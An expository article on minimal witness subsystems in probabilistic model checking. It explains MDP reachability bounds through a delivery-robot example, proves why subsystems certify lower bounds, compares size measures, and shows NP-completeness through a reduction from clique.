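# Minimal witness subsystems for probability bounds in Markov decision processes

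## Markov decision processes and bounds on the probability of failure

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a system that moves from state to state partly by choice and partly by chance. Each state offers one or more actions, and each action has a fixed probability of leading to each possible next state. Engineers and computer scientists use MDPs to describe robots, communication protocols and control software. They use programs called probabilistic model checkers to compute how likely the system is to succeed or fail. The result is often a bound, such as that the system crashes with probability at most 0.15, whichever actions it takes.

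A reviewer who has to approve the system may trust this number and still ask why it holds, since the tool reduces a model that may have thousands or millions of states to one figure. One possible answer is a minimal witness subsystem, a part of the model, as small as possible, that establishes the bound by itself. What this part must establish depends on the exact meaning of the bound, which requires some definitions.

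Such bounds matter most where a failure can hurt people. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) surveys 25 years of applications, including the assessment of safety integrity levels, the acceptable probabilities or rates of failure that underlie various technical standards. Its examples include an airbag system, pacemaker designs and spacecraft. Most such safety analyses use models that include chance but no decisions. MDPs are especially useful in robotics, where a controller has to make decisions. In one long-term project described in the survey, mobile robots in offices and care homes ran MDP analyses repeatedly inside their own control software.

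### States, actions and schedulers

An MDP consists of a finite set of states, including an initial state s0, a finite set of actions, and a transition function P. For an action α available in state s, P(s, α, t) is the probability that the next state is t. These probabilities add up to 1 over all states t. Some actions may be unavailable in some states, as Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) make explicit in their definition in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*. If every state has exactly one available action, the MDP is a Markov chain.

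A path, or run, is a sequence of states and actions in which every step has positive probability. In a Markov chain, the probability of a finite path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. In an MDP where some states offer several actions, path probabilities also depend on which actions the system takes. A scheduler (also called a policy, strategy or adversary) determines these probabilities. It is a rule for choosing an available action in the current state based on the path so far, possibly at random. A scheduler is memoryless if its choice depends only on the current state, and deterministic if it never randomises.

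Once a scheduler σ is fixed, the MDP behaves as a Markov chain, and Pr^σ(reach goal) is the sum of the probabilities of all finite paths that start in s0 and end on their first visit to the state goal. Ábrahám, Becker and colleagues explain in *Counterexample Generation for Discrete-Time Markov Models* that without the restriction to first visits, the sum would count a path and its extensions separately.

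The probability of reaching goal depends on the scheduler. Pr^min(reach goal) is the lowest value over all schedulers and Pr^max(reach goal) the highest. *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints* (Funke, Jantsch and Baier, 2019) relies throughout on the standard result that each value is attained by some memoryless deterministic scheduler. Memory and randomization therefore cannot lower the minimum or raise the maximum, and only finitely many schedulers need to be considered.

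Finitely many can still be a great many. Twenty states with two actions each already allow 2^20 memoryless deterministic schedulers, more than a million. Model checkers therefore solve equations instead of trying schedulers one by one. If p(s) stands for the maximal probability of reaching goal from s, then p(goal) = 1, p(s) = 0 wherever goal is out of reach, and in every other state

p(s) = max over the actions α in s of Σ P(s, α, t) · p(t), with the sum over all next states t.

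For the minimal probability, a minimum replaces the maximum, and p(s) = 0 wherever some scheduler can avoid goal altogether.

### The delivery robot

In a small example, a delivery robot starts in state s0 with a parcel and chooses between two routes, the actions α and β. Each route takes it to one of three places, a, b or c, and from there it either delivers the parcel (goal) or crashes (fail). It has no choice of action in a, b or c.

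| State | Action | Next states |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | α | a with 0.8, b with 0.2 |
| s0 | β | a with 0.9, c with 0.1 |
| a | drive on | goal with 0.95, fail with 0.05 |
| b | drive on | goal with 0.8, fail with 0.2 |
| c | drive on | goal with 0.5, fail with 0.5 |

Leaving aside the two end states, this is a four-state MDP. It has two memoryless deterministic schedulers, one for each route:

Under α: 0.8 · 0.95 + 0.2 · 0.8 = 0.76 + 0.16 = 0.92.

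Under β: 0.9 · 0.95 + 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.855 + 0.05 = 0.905.

Hence Pr^min(reach goal) = 0.905 and Pr^max(reach goal) = 0.92. Route β is worse than α even though it leads to the safest place, a, more often, because the remaining tenth of its runs pass through c, where half of them crash. A scheduler that takes α with probability q and β otherwise delivers the parcel with probability 0.905 + 0.015q. This always lies between the two pure values, so randomising changes neither the minimum nor the maximum.

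The crash probability is 0.08 under α and 0.095 under β, so it is guaranteed to be at most 0.15 whatever the robot does.

### Goal, fail and runs that never end

The step from delivery probabilities to crash probabilities relied on every run of the robot ending after two moves, but a model with loops may contain runs that never end. The theory of witnesses rules these out with the standing assumption that, under every scheduler, the system reaches goal or fail with probability 1. Both states are absorbing, meaning the system never leaves them.

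Funke and colleagues start from a condition that looks weaker and is easier to check: from every state and under every scheduler, the probability of reaching goal or fail is greater than 0. In a finite model, this is equivalent to requiring that the probability be 1. If the model has n states besides goal and fail, and its smallest positive transition probability is p, then under this condition a run from any state reaches goal or fail within n steps with probability at least p^n. The probability that it has reached neither after k · n steps is at most (1 − p^n)^k, which tends to 0 as k grows.

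Under the assumption, for every scheduler σ,

Pr^σ(reach goal) + Pr^σ(reach fail) = 1,

since a run cannot end in both places and almost surely ends in one. The scheduler that makes a crash most likely is thus the one that makes delivery least likely, and

Pr^max(reach fail) = max over σ of (1 − Pr^σ(reach goal)) = 1 − Pr^min(reach goal).

For the robot, this gives Pr^max(reach fail) = 1 − 0.905 = 0.095. The same argument with minimum and maximum exchanged gives Pr^min(reach fail) = 1 − 0.92 = 0.08.

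The identity needs the assumption. Suppose the robot had a third action, "wait", in s0 that leads back to s0 with probability 1. A scheduler that always waits never delivers and never crashes. Then Pr^min(reach goal) drops to 0 while Pr^max(reach fail) stays at 0.095, and the two no longer add up to 1. The state s0 together with the action "wait" is an end component, a set of states and actions in which a scheduler can keep the system forever. For models that contain end components, Funke and colleagues point to a standard preprocessing step that merges each maximal end component (one not contained in a larger one) into a single state. Guarantees about systems meant to run forever need different treatment.

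### Four kinds of threshold claim

Each claim bounds Pr^min or Pr^max from above or below by a threshold λ, which gives four kinds of claim. Funke and colleagues sort them by whether they must hold for all schedulers or only for at least one. The last column of the table shows whether each claim holds for the robot at λ = 0.91, which lies between the values of its two routes.

| Claim | Meaning | Equivalent claim about fail | Robot, λ = 0.91 |
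|---|---|---|---|
| Pr^min(reach goal) ≥ λ | Every scheduler reaches goal with probability at least λ | Pr^max(reach fail) ≤ 1 − λ | False: β gives 0.905 |
| Pr^max(reach goal) ≥ λ | Some scheduler reaches goal with probability at least λ | Pr^min(reach fail) ≤ 1 − λ | True: α gives 0.92 |
| Pr^max(reach goal) ≤ λ | Every scheduler reaches goal with probability at most λ | Pr^min(reach fail) ≥ 1 − λ | False: α gives 0.92 |
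| Pr^min(reach goal) ≤ λ | Some scheduler reaches goal with probability at most λ | Pr^max(reach fail) ≥ 1 − λ | True: β gives 0.905 |

Whether a bound concerns all schedulers or only some depends on the direction of the inequality as well as on the choice of minimum or maximum. A minimum above the threshold means that the probability is above it under every scheduler, whereas a minimum below the threshold means that this is so under at least one. The "some scheduler" readings also depend on the result that a scheduler attains the optimum. Without this result, Pr^max could equal λ even if the probability were below λ under every scheduler.

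Witness subsystems are used for two lower bounds on the probability of reaching goal. The universal bound is Pr^min(reach goal) ≥ λ, and the existential bound is Pr^max(reach goal) ≥ λ. The reviewer's guarantee, "crashes with probability at most 0.15 whatever it does", is a universal bound, because it means Pr^max(reach fail) ≤ 0.15, which is the same as Pr^min(reach goal) ≥ 0.85.

Which bound a review needs depends on who controls the choices. Hensel, Junges and colleagues (2020), in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*, distinguish two uses of choice in a model. It can represent an environment that may work against the system, or a design decision that the engineers have left open and want to make as well as possible. Only the universal bound is useful against an environment. For an open design decision, the existential bound may be enough, provided that the engineers then build in the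 scheduler that attains it. The robot's makers may therefore claim 0.92 if they can fix the route in software, but only 0.905 if a dispatcher or the traffic determines it.

A universal bound can also be too pessimistic, because its worst case covers schedulers that see the entire state of the model, including facts no real opponent could know, such as the internal state of a remote process. For such cases, Hensel and colleagues recommend a partially observable MDP, in which the scheduler must decide from observations. An ordinary MDP can still support a safety claim, since it errs by overestimating the probability of failure, but it may lead a reviewer to reject a system that is safe enough.

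### What a model checker returns

PRISM and Storm are widely used probabilistic model checkers. The user supplies a model and a property. Hensel and colleagues describe three possible outcomes in the simplest case: the property holds, it is violated, or the tool runs out of time or memory. On an MDP, a property with a threshold, such as "P>=0.85" for reaching goal, requires that the probability meet the bound "for all possible policies/strategies", according to PRISM's *The P operator*. To get the minimal or maximal probability itself, the user writes "Pmin=?" or "Pmax=?". On request, the tool also returns a scheduler that attains that probability.

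The computed probability is usually an approximation. Many of the methods in PRISM's *Solution methods and options* compute successive estimates and stop once these are close enough together. Volk and colleagues show how much the stopping rule can matter, using Storm to analyse a children's board game in which the players try to pick all the fruit in an orchard before a raven arrives. With the best play they win with probability 0.6314, but Storm returned 0.5815 when Volk and colleagues loosened the precision from its default of 10^-6 to 0.1. A reviewer with a threshold of 0.6 would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the looser run. Nobody would choose that setting for a safety case, and Storm also offers exact rational arithmetic, but a reviewer who sees only the final number cannot tell how it was computed.

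The scheduler does not settle the reviewer's question either. The orchard model has 22,469 states, and an optimal scheduler is a list with an entry for each one. Volk and colleagues tried to compress the list into a decision tree and at first got one with 15 layers, which they call "not particularly helpful". They found a small decision tree only after adding suitable predicates by hand and running a computationally intensive search. Its rule amounts to picking from the fullest tree in the orchard, which is good advice for a player but does not show which parts of the game account for the 0.6314.

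A universal bound is harder to justify because the scheduler returned with Pr^min is the worst one. For the robot, the tool would return β and the value 0.905. This proves that the guarantee cannot be higher than 0.905, but the reviewer wants to know why it is not lower, and β alone is no evidence for that. The evidence must also cover α and, in a larger model, every other scheduler.

### Why one run is not enough

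In model checking without probabilities, a single run is enough to explain why a safety property is violated. If the property is "the robot never crashes", the run from s0 by β to c and then to fail refutes it. An engineer can replay that run step by step without considering the rest of the model.

Now consider the claim that the robot crashes with probability at most 0.06 under every scheduler. It is false, since β gives 0.095. The crash through c has probability 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.05 and the crash through a has probability 0.9 · 0.05 = 0.045. Neither exceeds 0.06 alone, so both are needed to refute the claim. Han, Katoen and Damman (2009), in *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking*, made this point for Markov chains in general. The most probable path to a bad state, which they call the strongest evidence, may have a probability far below the threshold, so a counterexample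 is typically a set of paths.

Explaining a bound that holds raises the same problem, and the choice of scheduler makes it worse. The reviewer's threshold for reaching goal is 0.85. Under β, the delivery through a is enough on its own, with probability 0.855. Under α, the most likely delivery has probability only 0.76, so the run through b, with probability 0.16, is also needed. An explanation of the universal bound must contain enough runs for each scheduler, and in a model with loops there may be infinitely many of them. A part of the model can contain all these runs without listing them.

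## What a witness subsystem is and why it proves a bound

A witness subsystem is a part of the model that contains enough successful runs to meet the bound by itself. To test whether a part is a witness, an analyst deletes the rest of the model, counts every run that enters the deleted region as a failure, and recomputes the probability of reaching goal. If the result is still at least λ, the bound also holds for the full model, because deleting parts of the model cannot raise this probability.

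### The definition

Funke and colleagues start from an MDP M with an initial state s0 and the two absorbing states goal and fail. A subsystem M′ of M is an MDP that meets three conditions:

1. The states of M′ are some or all of the states of M, and s0, goal and fail are among them.
2. Every state of M′ offers the same actions as it does in M.
3. Every transition of M′ to a state other than fail has the same probability as in M. Transitions may be missing, but none may be new or have a different probability.

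The probabilities of each action still have to add up to 1, so whatever an action loses through deletions goes to fail:

P′(s, α, fail) = 1 − Σ P′(s, α, t), with the sum over all kept states t other than fail.

A witness for the universal bound Pr^min(reach goal) ≥ λ is a subsystem whose own minimal probability of reaching goal is at least λ. For the existential bound Pr^max(reach goal) ≥ λ, the subsystem's own maximal probability of reaching goal must be at least λ.

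Suppose an analyst deletes state c from the delivery robot model. This changes the row for route β, which still leads to a with probability 0.9 but now leads directly to fail, instead of to c, with probability 0.1. The rows for route α and places a and b stay the same.

The definition also allows an analyst to delete a single transition and keep the states it connects. Often, though, the analyst chooses only which states to keep, and all transitions between them stay. Baier, Chau and colleagues (2025), in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, call the result the subsystem induced by these states. Below, {s0, a, b} stands for the subsystem induced by s0, a, b and the two end states.

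Some papers drop the lost probability instead of sending it to fail. *Witnessing Subsystems for Probabilistic Systems with Low Tree Width* (2021), for example, allows the probabilities of an action in a subsystem to add up to less than 1. Without c, route β would then lead to a with probability 0.9 and nowhere with probability 0.1. A run that goes nowhere does not reach goal, so the probability of reaching goal is the same either way. Baier and colleagues treat the two definitions as equivalent. Leaving out fail makes the mathematics a little simpler, but the version with fail is easier to read in a safety argument because it shows that the deleted part counts as a crash.

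### Why a bound on the part holds for the whole

The step from the part to the whole rests on a lemma that Funke and colleagues prove for both kinds of bound. If M′ is a subsystem of M, then

Pr^min(reach goal) in M′ ≤ Pr^min(reach goal) in M, and

Pr^max(reach goal) in M′ ≤ Pr^max(reach goal) in M.

The proof first compares the two models under one scheduler. Let σ be a memoryless scheduler for M. It also works as a scheduler for M′, since every kept state still offers the action that σ picks there. Now take any run of M′ that reaches goal. It never enters fail, because no run leaves fail again, so all its transitions are ones that have the same probability in M′ and in M. The same run therefore exists in M and is equally probable there. Adding up all successful runs gives

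Pr^σ(reach goal) in M′ ≤ Pr^σ(reach goal) in M.

The difference between the two sides is the total probability of those successful runs of M that use a deleted state or transition.

For the minimum, let σ be a scheduler that attains it in M. In M′, σ reaches goal with at most the same probability, so the minimum of M′ is at most that of M. For the maximum, let σ be a scheduler that attains it in M′. Adding arbitrary choices for the deleted states gives a scheduler for M that reaches goal with at least the same probability, so the maximum of M is at least that of M′. Therefore, if the minimum or maximum probability of reaching goal in M′ is at least λ, so is the corresponding probability in M.

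The argument still holds when the system has loops, which can produce infinitely many successful runs. Ábrahám and colleagues work through a nine-state Markov chain that reaches its target state with probability 11/12. Keeping only four of the states, including the target, lowers the probability to 5/12. Also deleting a shortcut between two of these four leaves only the successful runs that go round a certain loop k times, for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each has probability 1/4 · (1/4)^k, so the total falls to 1/3.

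It also follows that a witness remains a witness when an analyst restores deleted states, and that a witness for λ is a witness for every smaller threshold. The converse of the lemma is false. The whole model can meet a bound that a part of it misses, because the deleted states may supply the missing probability.

The lemma is useful only for lower bounds. The subsystem {s0}, which keeps only the initial state and the end states, reaches goal with probability 0. It satisfies every upper bound on that probability whether or not the full model does, so it is not evidence for any of them. For this reason, Jantsch, Harder and colleagues (2020) restrict the search to lower bounds in *SWITSS*, a paper on a program that computes small witnesses.

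### The robot at λ = 0.85

The robot model is small enough for us to list every subsystem that a choice of states induces. In each one, the probability of reaching goal is the sum of the probabilities of the successful runs that remain. Under α, these runs can contribute 0.76 through a and 0.16 through b. Under β, they can contribute 0.855 through a and 0.05 through c.

| Kept states | Under α | Under β | Minimum | Maximum |
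|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s0, a | 0.76 | 0.855 | 0.76 | 0.855 |
| s0, b | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| s0, c | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| s0, a, b | 0.92 | 0.855 | 0.855 | 0.92 |
| s0, a, c | 0.76 | 0.905 | 0.76 | 0.905 |
| s0, b, c | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| s0, a, b, c | 0.92 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.92 |

The subsystem {s0, a, b} is a witness for the universal bound Pr^min(reach goal) ≥ 0.85, because its minimum probability of reaching goal is 0.855. The only other witness is the full model. The subsystem {s0, a} is not a witness, because a scheduler that takes α reaches goal there with probability only 0.76.

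For the existential bound Pr^max(reach goal) ≥ 0.85, the states {s0, a} are enough, because only one scheduler has to meet the threshold. The scheduler that takes β reaches the goal with probability 0.855.

The table also shows why a witness for the worst scheduler alone is not enough to prove the universal bound. In the full model, the worst route is β, and {s0, a} keeps enough runs for 0.85 under it. But deleting b makes α the worse route, and α falls below the threshold. The worst scheduler depends on which states are deleted, so a universal witness must meet the bound under every scheduler.

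The existential bound has a similar problem. Route α has the highest probability in the full model, 0.92, but it needs both a and b to exceed 0.85, whereas the inferior route β needs only a. Ábrahám and colleagues make the general point that the scheduler with the highest probability need not be the one with the smallest sufficient subsystem. A search for a small subsystem must therefore choose the scheduler and the states together.

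### Why every action has to stay

The second condition of the definition requires a kept state to keep all its actions. Funke and colleagues include it because otherwise one could remove the actions that cause low probabilities and get a higher minimum in the part than in the whole. A universal witness would then prove nothing. Suppose an analyst could delete route β from the robot's model, so that s0 offers only α. The minimal probability of reaching goal would rise from 0.905 to 0.92. The remaining part would meet the bound Pr^min(reach goal) ≥ 0.91, which is false for the real robot because a dispatcher can still send it along β.

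The proof needs the condition only for the minimum. That argument takes a scheduler for M and applies it to M′, which works only if M′ still offers every action that the scheduler may pick. The argument for the maximum applies a scheduler for M′ to M, so it needs only that M offers every action of M′, which remains true when actions are deleted from M′.

An analyst may therefore drop the condition for existential bounds. The witness {s0, a} does not need route α, so the explanation can be shortened to one line: β leads to a with probability 0.9, and delivery from a succeeds with probability 0.95. Funke and colleagues note that dropping the condition gives the older definition, which Ralf Wimmer, Nils Jansen and colleagues had used for maximal probabilities.

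Even under the strict definition, an analyst can effectively discard an action by deleting all its transitions, so that it leads to fail with probability 1. For the maximum, this is equivalent to removing the action, because a scheduler that maximizes the probability never needs to choose it. But if α leads straight to fail, a scheduler that minimizes the probability can pick it at once, and the minimum drops to 0. Universal witnesses are therefore harder to make small. An analyst can leave out places the robot might reach, but the witness must account for every decision possible in the places that remain.

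### From a limit on crashes to a witness

Safety requirements usually come as upper bounds on something bad, such as "the robot crashes with probability at most 0.15, whatever it does". Witnesses exist only for lower bounds, so the requirement has to change its form first. Since every run of the robot ends in goal or fail,

Pr^max(reach fail) ≤ 0.15 holds exactly when Pr^min(reach goal) ≥ 0.85.

The conversion also determines how deleted states affect the result. In the converted form, each deletion makes the robot look more dangerous, so a part that still meets the requirement is evidence that the whole model does too. If the analyst had kept the requirement as an upper bound on crashes and dropped the deleted probability, each deletion would have made the robot look safer, and an empty model would have had a crash probability of zero.

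In {s0, a, b}, the crash probability is 0.08 under α, as before. Under β it is 0.9 · 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.145, which is higher than the true value of 0.095 but still below 0.15. The increase comes from c, where half the runs crash in reality but all of them crash in the subsystem. The reviewer can therefore be sure that even if every state left out of the witness meant a certain crash, the robot would crash with probability at most 0.145. In the doctoral thesis *Certificates and Witnesses for Probabilistic Model Checking*, Jantsch (2022) explains witnesses in the same way, as parts that meet the bound even if all other states become traps from which the target is out of reach.

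The witness {s0, a, b} therefore does not depend on what happens in c. Even if the engineers were wrong to put the chance of a crash there at 0.5, or c leads to states missing from the model, the guarantee still holds, because {s0, a, b} is also a subsystem of the corrected model and the lemma applies to that model too. The reviewer still has to trust that β leads to c no more than a tenth of the time, that s0 has no third route, and that the figures for α, a and b are right.

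Conversely, if a set of states is not a witness, then the bound fails in some model that agrees with the original on those states, namely the one in which every other state leads straight to a crash. If b led straight to a crash, route α would crash with probability 0.8 · 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.24, so the guarantee of 0.15 depends on b being reasonably safe. A set of states is therefore a witness exactly when the bound holds in every model that agrees with the original on those states.

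The conversion assumes that no run goes on forever. If s0 had an extra action "wait", Pr^min(reach goal) would drop to 0, and the safety requirement would still be true but have no witness. In this example, removing "wait" makes {s0, a, b} a witness again and leaves the highest crash probability unchanged, because waiting never causes a crash.

A reviewer who has a witness must still check that the minimum probability in the subsystem is at least 0.85. Funke and colleagues point out that this is as hard as checking the bound on a full model, so they pair each witness with a Farkas certificate, a list of numbers that makes the check easy.

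### From counterexamples to witnesses

Researchers first used such subsystems as counterexamples, to explain why a system fails a requirement. The subsystems were an alternative to sets of paths, the earlier form of counterexample.

Aljazzar and Leue (2009), in *Generation of Counterexamples for Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, observed that one cannot simply add up the probabilities of the most probable paths in an MDP, because there may be no scheduler under which all of them can occur. For example, the robot's crash through b has probability 0.04 under α, and its crash through c has probability 0.05 under β. The sum, 0.09, exceeds the claimed bound of 0.06, but the robot takes only one route on each trip, so no mixture of the two routes makes these two crashes together more likely than 0.05. Aljazzar and Leue therefore counted only paths that are possible under one common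 scheduler, and called the others "noise".

Lists of paths can also become too long to use. Ábrahám and colleagues give an extreme case, a chain with two states. From the first state, a run returns to it with probability 1/2 and moves to the second with probability 1/2, so it eventually reaches the second state with probability 1. Refuting the claim that this probability is below 1 requires listing infinitely many paths, whereas a subsystem that refutes it contains only the two states and their transitions. In *Minimal Counterexamples for Linear-Time Probabilistic Verification*, Wimmer, Jansen and colleagues (2014) say the main advantage of subsystems is that they are never larger than the model itself.

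Such a part is called a critical subsystem. Aljazzar and Leue (2010), in *Directed explicit state-space search in the generation of counterexamples*, gave the first method for finding one by graph search. They worked with Markov chains and used the term "diagnostic subgraph". Their search starts at the initial state and adds states on paths to the bad event until the probability of reaching that event within the collected part exceeds the limit. In 2011 Jansen and colleagues proposed a search that starts with a simplified version of the chain and restores detail where it matters. Neither method guarantees the smallest possible subsystem. Wimmer, Jansen and colleagues (2012), in *Minimal Critical Subsystems for Discrete-Time Markov Models*, were the first to compute critical subsystems with the fewest states, and they covered both Markov chains and MDPs.

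For an MDP, Wimmer and colleagues look for one scheduler that exceeds the limit, together with a small part of the Markov chain that this scheduler induces. One scheduler is enough because the claim they refute is about all schedulers. To refute "the robot crashes with probability at most 0.06, whatever it does", an engineer can fix β and keep s0, a and c, which gives a crash probability of 0.095, or fix α and keep s0, a and b, which gives 0.08. Omitted states are treated as places where the robot never crashes. If the engineer fixes β but keeps only s0 and c, every run through a counts as safe, and the resulting probability of 0.05 is too low to refute the claim.

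Formally, a critical subsystem is a witness for an existential bound, with the bad event as the goal. Funke and colleagues made this connection explicit. They kept essentially the same kind of subsystem but asked which part of a system is responsible for a bound that holds, rather than for a violation. They also extended the idea to universal bounds, and to their knowledge nobody had considered witnesses for these before.

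The extension needed new methods because the existing ones did not handle universal bounds. Jantsch and colleagues compared three earlier programs for computing subsystems and found that on MDPs all of them handled only lower bounds on maximal probabilities. Exchanging goal and fail does not solve this, because it turns Pr^min(reach goal) ≥ 0.85 into Pr^max(reach fail) ≤ 0.15, which is an upper bound. A program that searches for one scheduler with a high enough probability of reaching fail cannot show that no scheduler exceeds 0.15.

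## Counting the size of a witness, and the difficulty of finding a smallest one

The full model is a witness for every lower bound that it meets, so a witness is useful as an explanation only if it is much smaller than the model. An analyst can measure a witness's size in states, transitions or larger units such as system components, and the smallest witness can differ depending on the measure. Whichever measure the analyst uses, no known algorithm finds a smallest witness quickly in every model.

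### States, transitions or both

Funke and colleagues measure the size of a witness in three ways. A witness is state-minimal if no witness for the same bound has fewer states, transition-minimal if none has fewer transitions, and size-minimal if none has a smaller sum of states and transitions. A transition consists of a state, an action and a next state that the action reaches with positive probability, so an action with three possible outcomes counts as three transitions.

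The following Markov chain shows that the measures can disagree.

| State | Next states |
|---|---|
| s0 | u with 1/2, v1 with 1/2 |
| u | u, w and goal with 1/3 each |
| w | u, w and goal with 1/3 each |
| v1 | v2 with 1 |
| v2 | v3 with 1 |
| v3 | goal with 1 |

The chain reaches goal with probability 1. If the bound is only Pr(reach goal) ≥ 1/2, either branch is enough. The subsystem {s0, u, w} keeps the half of the runs that go to u. These runs may circle between u and w, but they reach goal with probability 1. The subsystem {s0, v1, v2, v3} keeps the other half.

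The counts below leave out the states goal and fail and their loops. They include the transition from s0 to fail that replaces the deleted branch.

| Witness | States | Transitions | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| {s0, u, w} | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| {s0, v1, v2, v3} | 4 | 5 | 9 |

Every witness for this bound contains one of these two. The v branch is a single path, so it contributes 1/2 if it is complete and nothing otherwise. If it is incomplete, u must reach goal with probability 1, which requires all transitions of u and w. So {s0, u, w} is state-minimal, while {s0, v1, v2, v3} is both transition-minimal and size-minimal.

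The witness with the fewest transitions does not always have the smallest sum of states and transitions. If the v branch had five states instead of three, its witness would have six states and seven transitions. It would still have fewer transitions than the other witness, seven against eight, but its sum would be larger, 13 against 11.

The right measure of size depends on how the reader will use the witness. Someone drawing it as a diagram will probably want few states, while someone who has to check every probability against test data will want few transitions, since each transition has its own probability.

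### Fewest, and nothing more to remove

A witness is called irreducible here if deleting any of its states breaks the bound. Both witnesses in the example are irreducible. Every state-minimal witness is irreducible, but not every irreducible witness is state-minimal, since {s0, v1, v2, v3} has four states and three are enough. If the v branch had a thousand states, the chain would have an irreducible witness of 1,001 states as well as the one with three.

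Irreducible witnesses are easy to find. The search starts with the full model, goes through the states other than s0 one by one, and deletes each state if the remaining subsystem still meets the bound. A single pass is enough because deletions never raise the probability of reaching goal, so a state that had to be kept must still be kept after further deletions. A model with n states therefore needs at most n ordinary model-checking runs.

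The result can depend on the order of deletions. In the example, trying to delete v1 first leads to {s0, u, w}, while trying u first leads to {s0, v1, v2, v3}. For the delivery robot at λ = 0.85, the order makes no difference because {s0, a, b} is the only witness besides the full model. In general, deleting states until no more can be removed guarantees that the witness has no superfluous states, but not that it is the smallest.

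### Turning transitions into states

A program that finds state-minimal witnesses can also find the other two kinds if the analyst first rewrites the model. Funke and colleagues give one way to rewrite it for each kind.

For size-minimality, we turn the model M into a new model N by adding a state in the middle of every transition. If M moves from s to t under action α with probability p, then N moves from s to a midpoint (s, α, t) with probability p, and from there to t with probability 1. Each run of M corresponds to exactly one run of N with the same probability. Deleting a midpoint in N has the same effect as deleting the transition in M, so the number of states kept in N equals the number of states plus the number of transitions kept in M. N has two transitions for each transition of M, so its size is linear in the size of M.

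For transition-minimality, only the transitions of M should count, so N has one state for each transition of M, together with s0, goal and fail. State (s, α, t) means that the system has just moved from s to t under α. The actions available there are those of t, and action β leads to (t, β, r) with probability P(t, β, r). The smallest set of states in N then corresponds to the smallest set of transitions in M.

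This second model can be much larger, because every transition into a state of M connects to every transition out of it. In the example, three transitions lead into u and three lead out, which gives nine transitions in N. If M has m transitions, N can have on the order of m² transitions. The main text of Funke and colleagues' paper associates linear growth with transition-minimality and quadratic growth with size-minimality, but the proof in the appendix gives the rates stated here.

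Neither construction counts the new transitions to fail that replace deleted ones. Without them, the two witnesses in the example have seven and four transitions instead of eight and five, so their order by size stays the same. Because of these reductions, most of the theory deals only with the number of states.

### Counting components or variable values

Counting states can be unhelpful when a short program generates thousands of them. In *High-Level Counterexamples for Probabilistic Automata*, Wimmer, Jansen and colleagues (2015) let the analyst choose the unit by attaching one or more labels to every transition and giving each label a weight. A set of labels determines a subsystem, which keeps only the transitions whose labels all belong to the set. The task is to find the set with the smallest total weight whose subsystem still exceeds the threshold.

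Different labels produce different measures:

- If every transition into a state t carries the label t, a smallest set of labels gives a state-minimal subsystem.
- If all transitions that come from one module of the program carry the name of that module, it gives the fewest modules.
- If there is a label for each value of each variable, it gives the fewest variable values.

Minimizing the number of values that variables take can leave gaps. A counter might take only the values 0, 2 and 7, for example. Wimmer and colleagues add further constraints for analysts who want an unbroken interval. They also treat networks of identical nodes, where an explanation that keeps different parts in different nodes would be confusing. Corresponding parts of all the nodes then share one label, whose weight is the number of nodes. The same scheme can count the program's commands, so an explanation can use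 the language in which the model was written.

Baier and colleagues use a simpler version, in which the labels belong to states and the size of a subsystem is the number of different labels in it. State-minimality is the special case in which every state has its own label. Suppose the delivery robot's starting point s0 has the label "depot", a has the label "corridor", and b and c both have the label "courtyard". The witness {s0, a, b} then has three labels, and so does the full model. Dropping c doesn't reduce the size by this count, because b also has the label "courtyard".

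### Why finding a smallest witness is hard

The witness problem is to decide whether a given Markov chain has a witness for Pr(reach goal) ≥ λ with at most k states. Funke and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, that is, in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and finding one would give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in NP.

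Researchers already knew that the problem is NP-complete for MDPs, and Ralf Wimmer and his co-authors conjectured in 2012 that the same is true of Markov chains. Funke and colleagues proved this, even for Markov chains without loops. A Markov chain has no scheduler to choose, and without loops the probability of reaching goal is a sum over finitely many paths. The difficulty therefore lies in choosing the states. The minimum and maximum probabilities coincide in a Markov chain, so the result applies to both universal and existential bounds.

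The witness problem is in NP because checking a proposed set of states only requires solving a system of linear equations, which takes polynomial time.

To show that the problem is also as hard as any in NP, Funke and colleagues translate the clique problem into it. A clique is a set of vertices in a graph with an edge between every two of them, and the clique problem asks whether a graph contains a clique of k vertices. It is one of the 21 problems that Richard Karp proved NP-complete in 1972.

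Given a graph with n vertices, the translation builds a Markov chain with one state for each vertex, one for each edge, and the states s0, goal and fail. Its transitions are as follows:

- From s0, the chain moves to each vertex with probability 1/n.
- From a vertex, it moves to each edge at that vertex with probability 1/n.
- From an edge, it moves to goal with probability 1.
- All remaining probability goes to fail.

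Each successful run goes from s0 to a vertex, then to an edge at that vertex, then to goal, and has probability 1/n². An edge therefore contributes 2/n² if the subsystem keeps both its ends, 1/n² if it keeps one, and nothing if it keeps neither. A clique of k vertices contains k(k − 1)/2 edges, each with both ends in the clique, so keeping the clique and its edges gives probability k(k − 1)/n². The translation uses this value as the threshold λ and allows k + k(k − 1)/2 + 3 states, where the 3 accounts for s0, goal and fail.

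Suppose we want to know whether a graph with vertices 1, 2, 3 and 4 contains a clique of three vertices. Edges 12, 13 and 23 form a triangle, and edge 34 attaches the fourth vertex. Here n = 4 and k = 3, so λ = 6/16 and a witness may have nine states, six of them vertices and edges. The full chain has eleven states and reaches goal with probability 8/16. The table shows some ways of choosing the six states.

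| Kept vertices | Kept edges | Successful runs | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 12, 13, 23 | 6 | 6/16 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 13, 23, 34 | 5 | 5/16 |
| 1, 3 | 12, 13, 23, 34 | 5 | 5/16 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | any two | 4 | 4/16 |

Only the triangle reaches the threshold.

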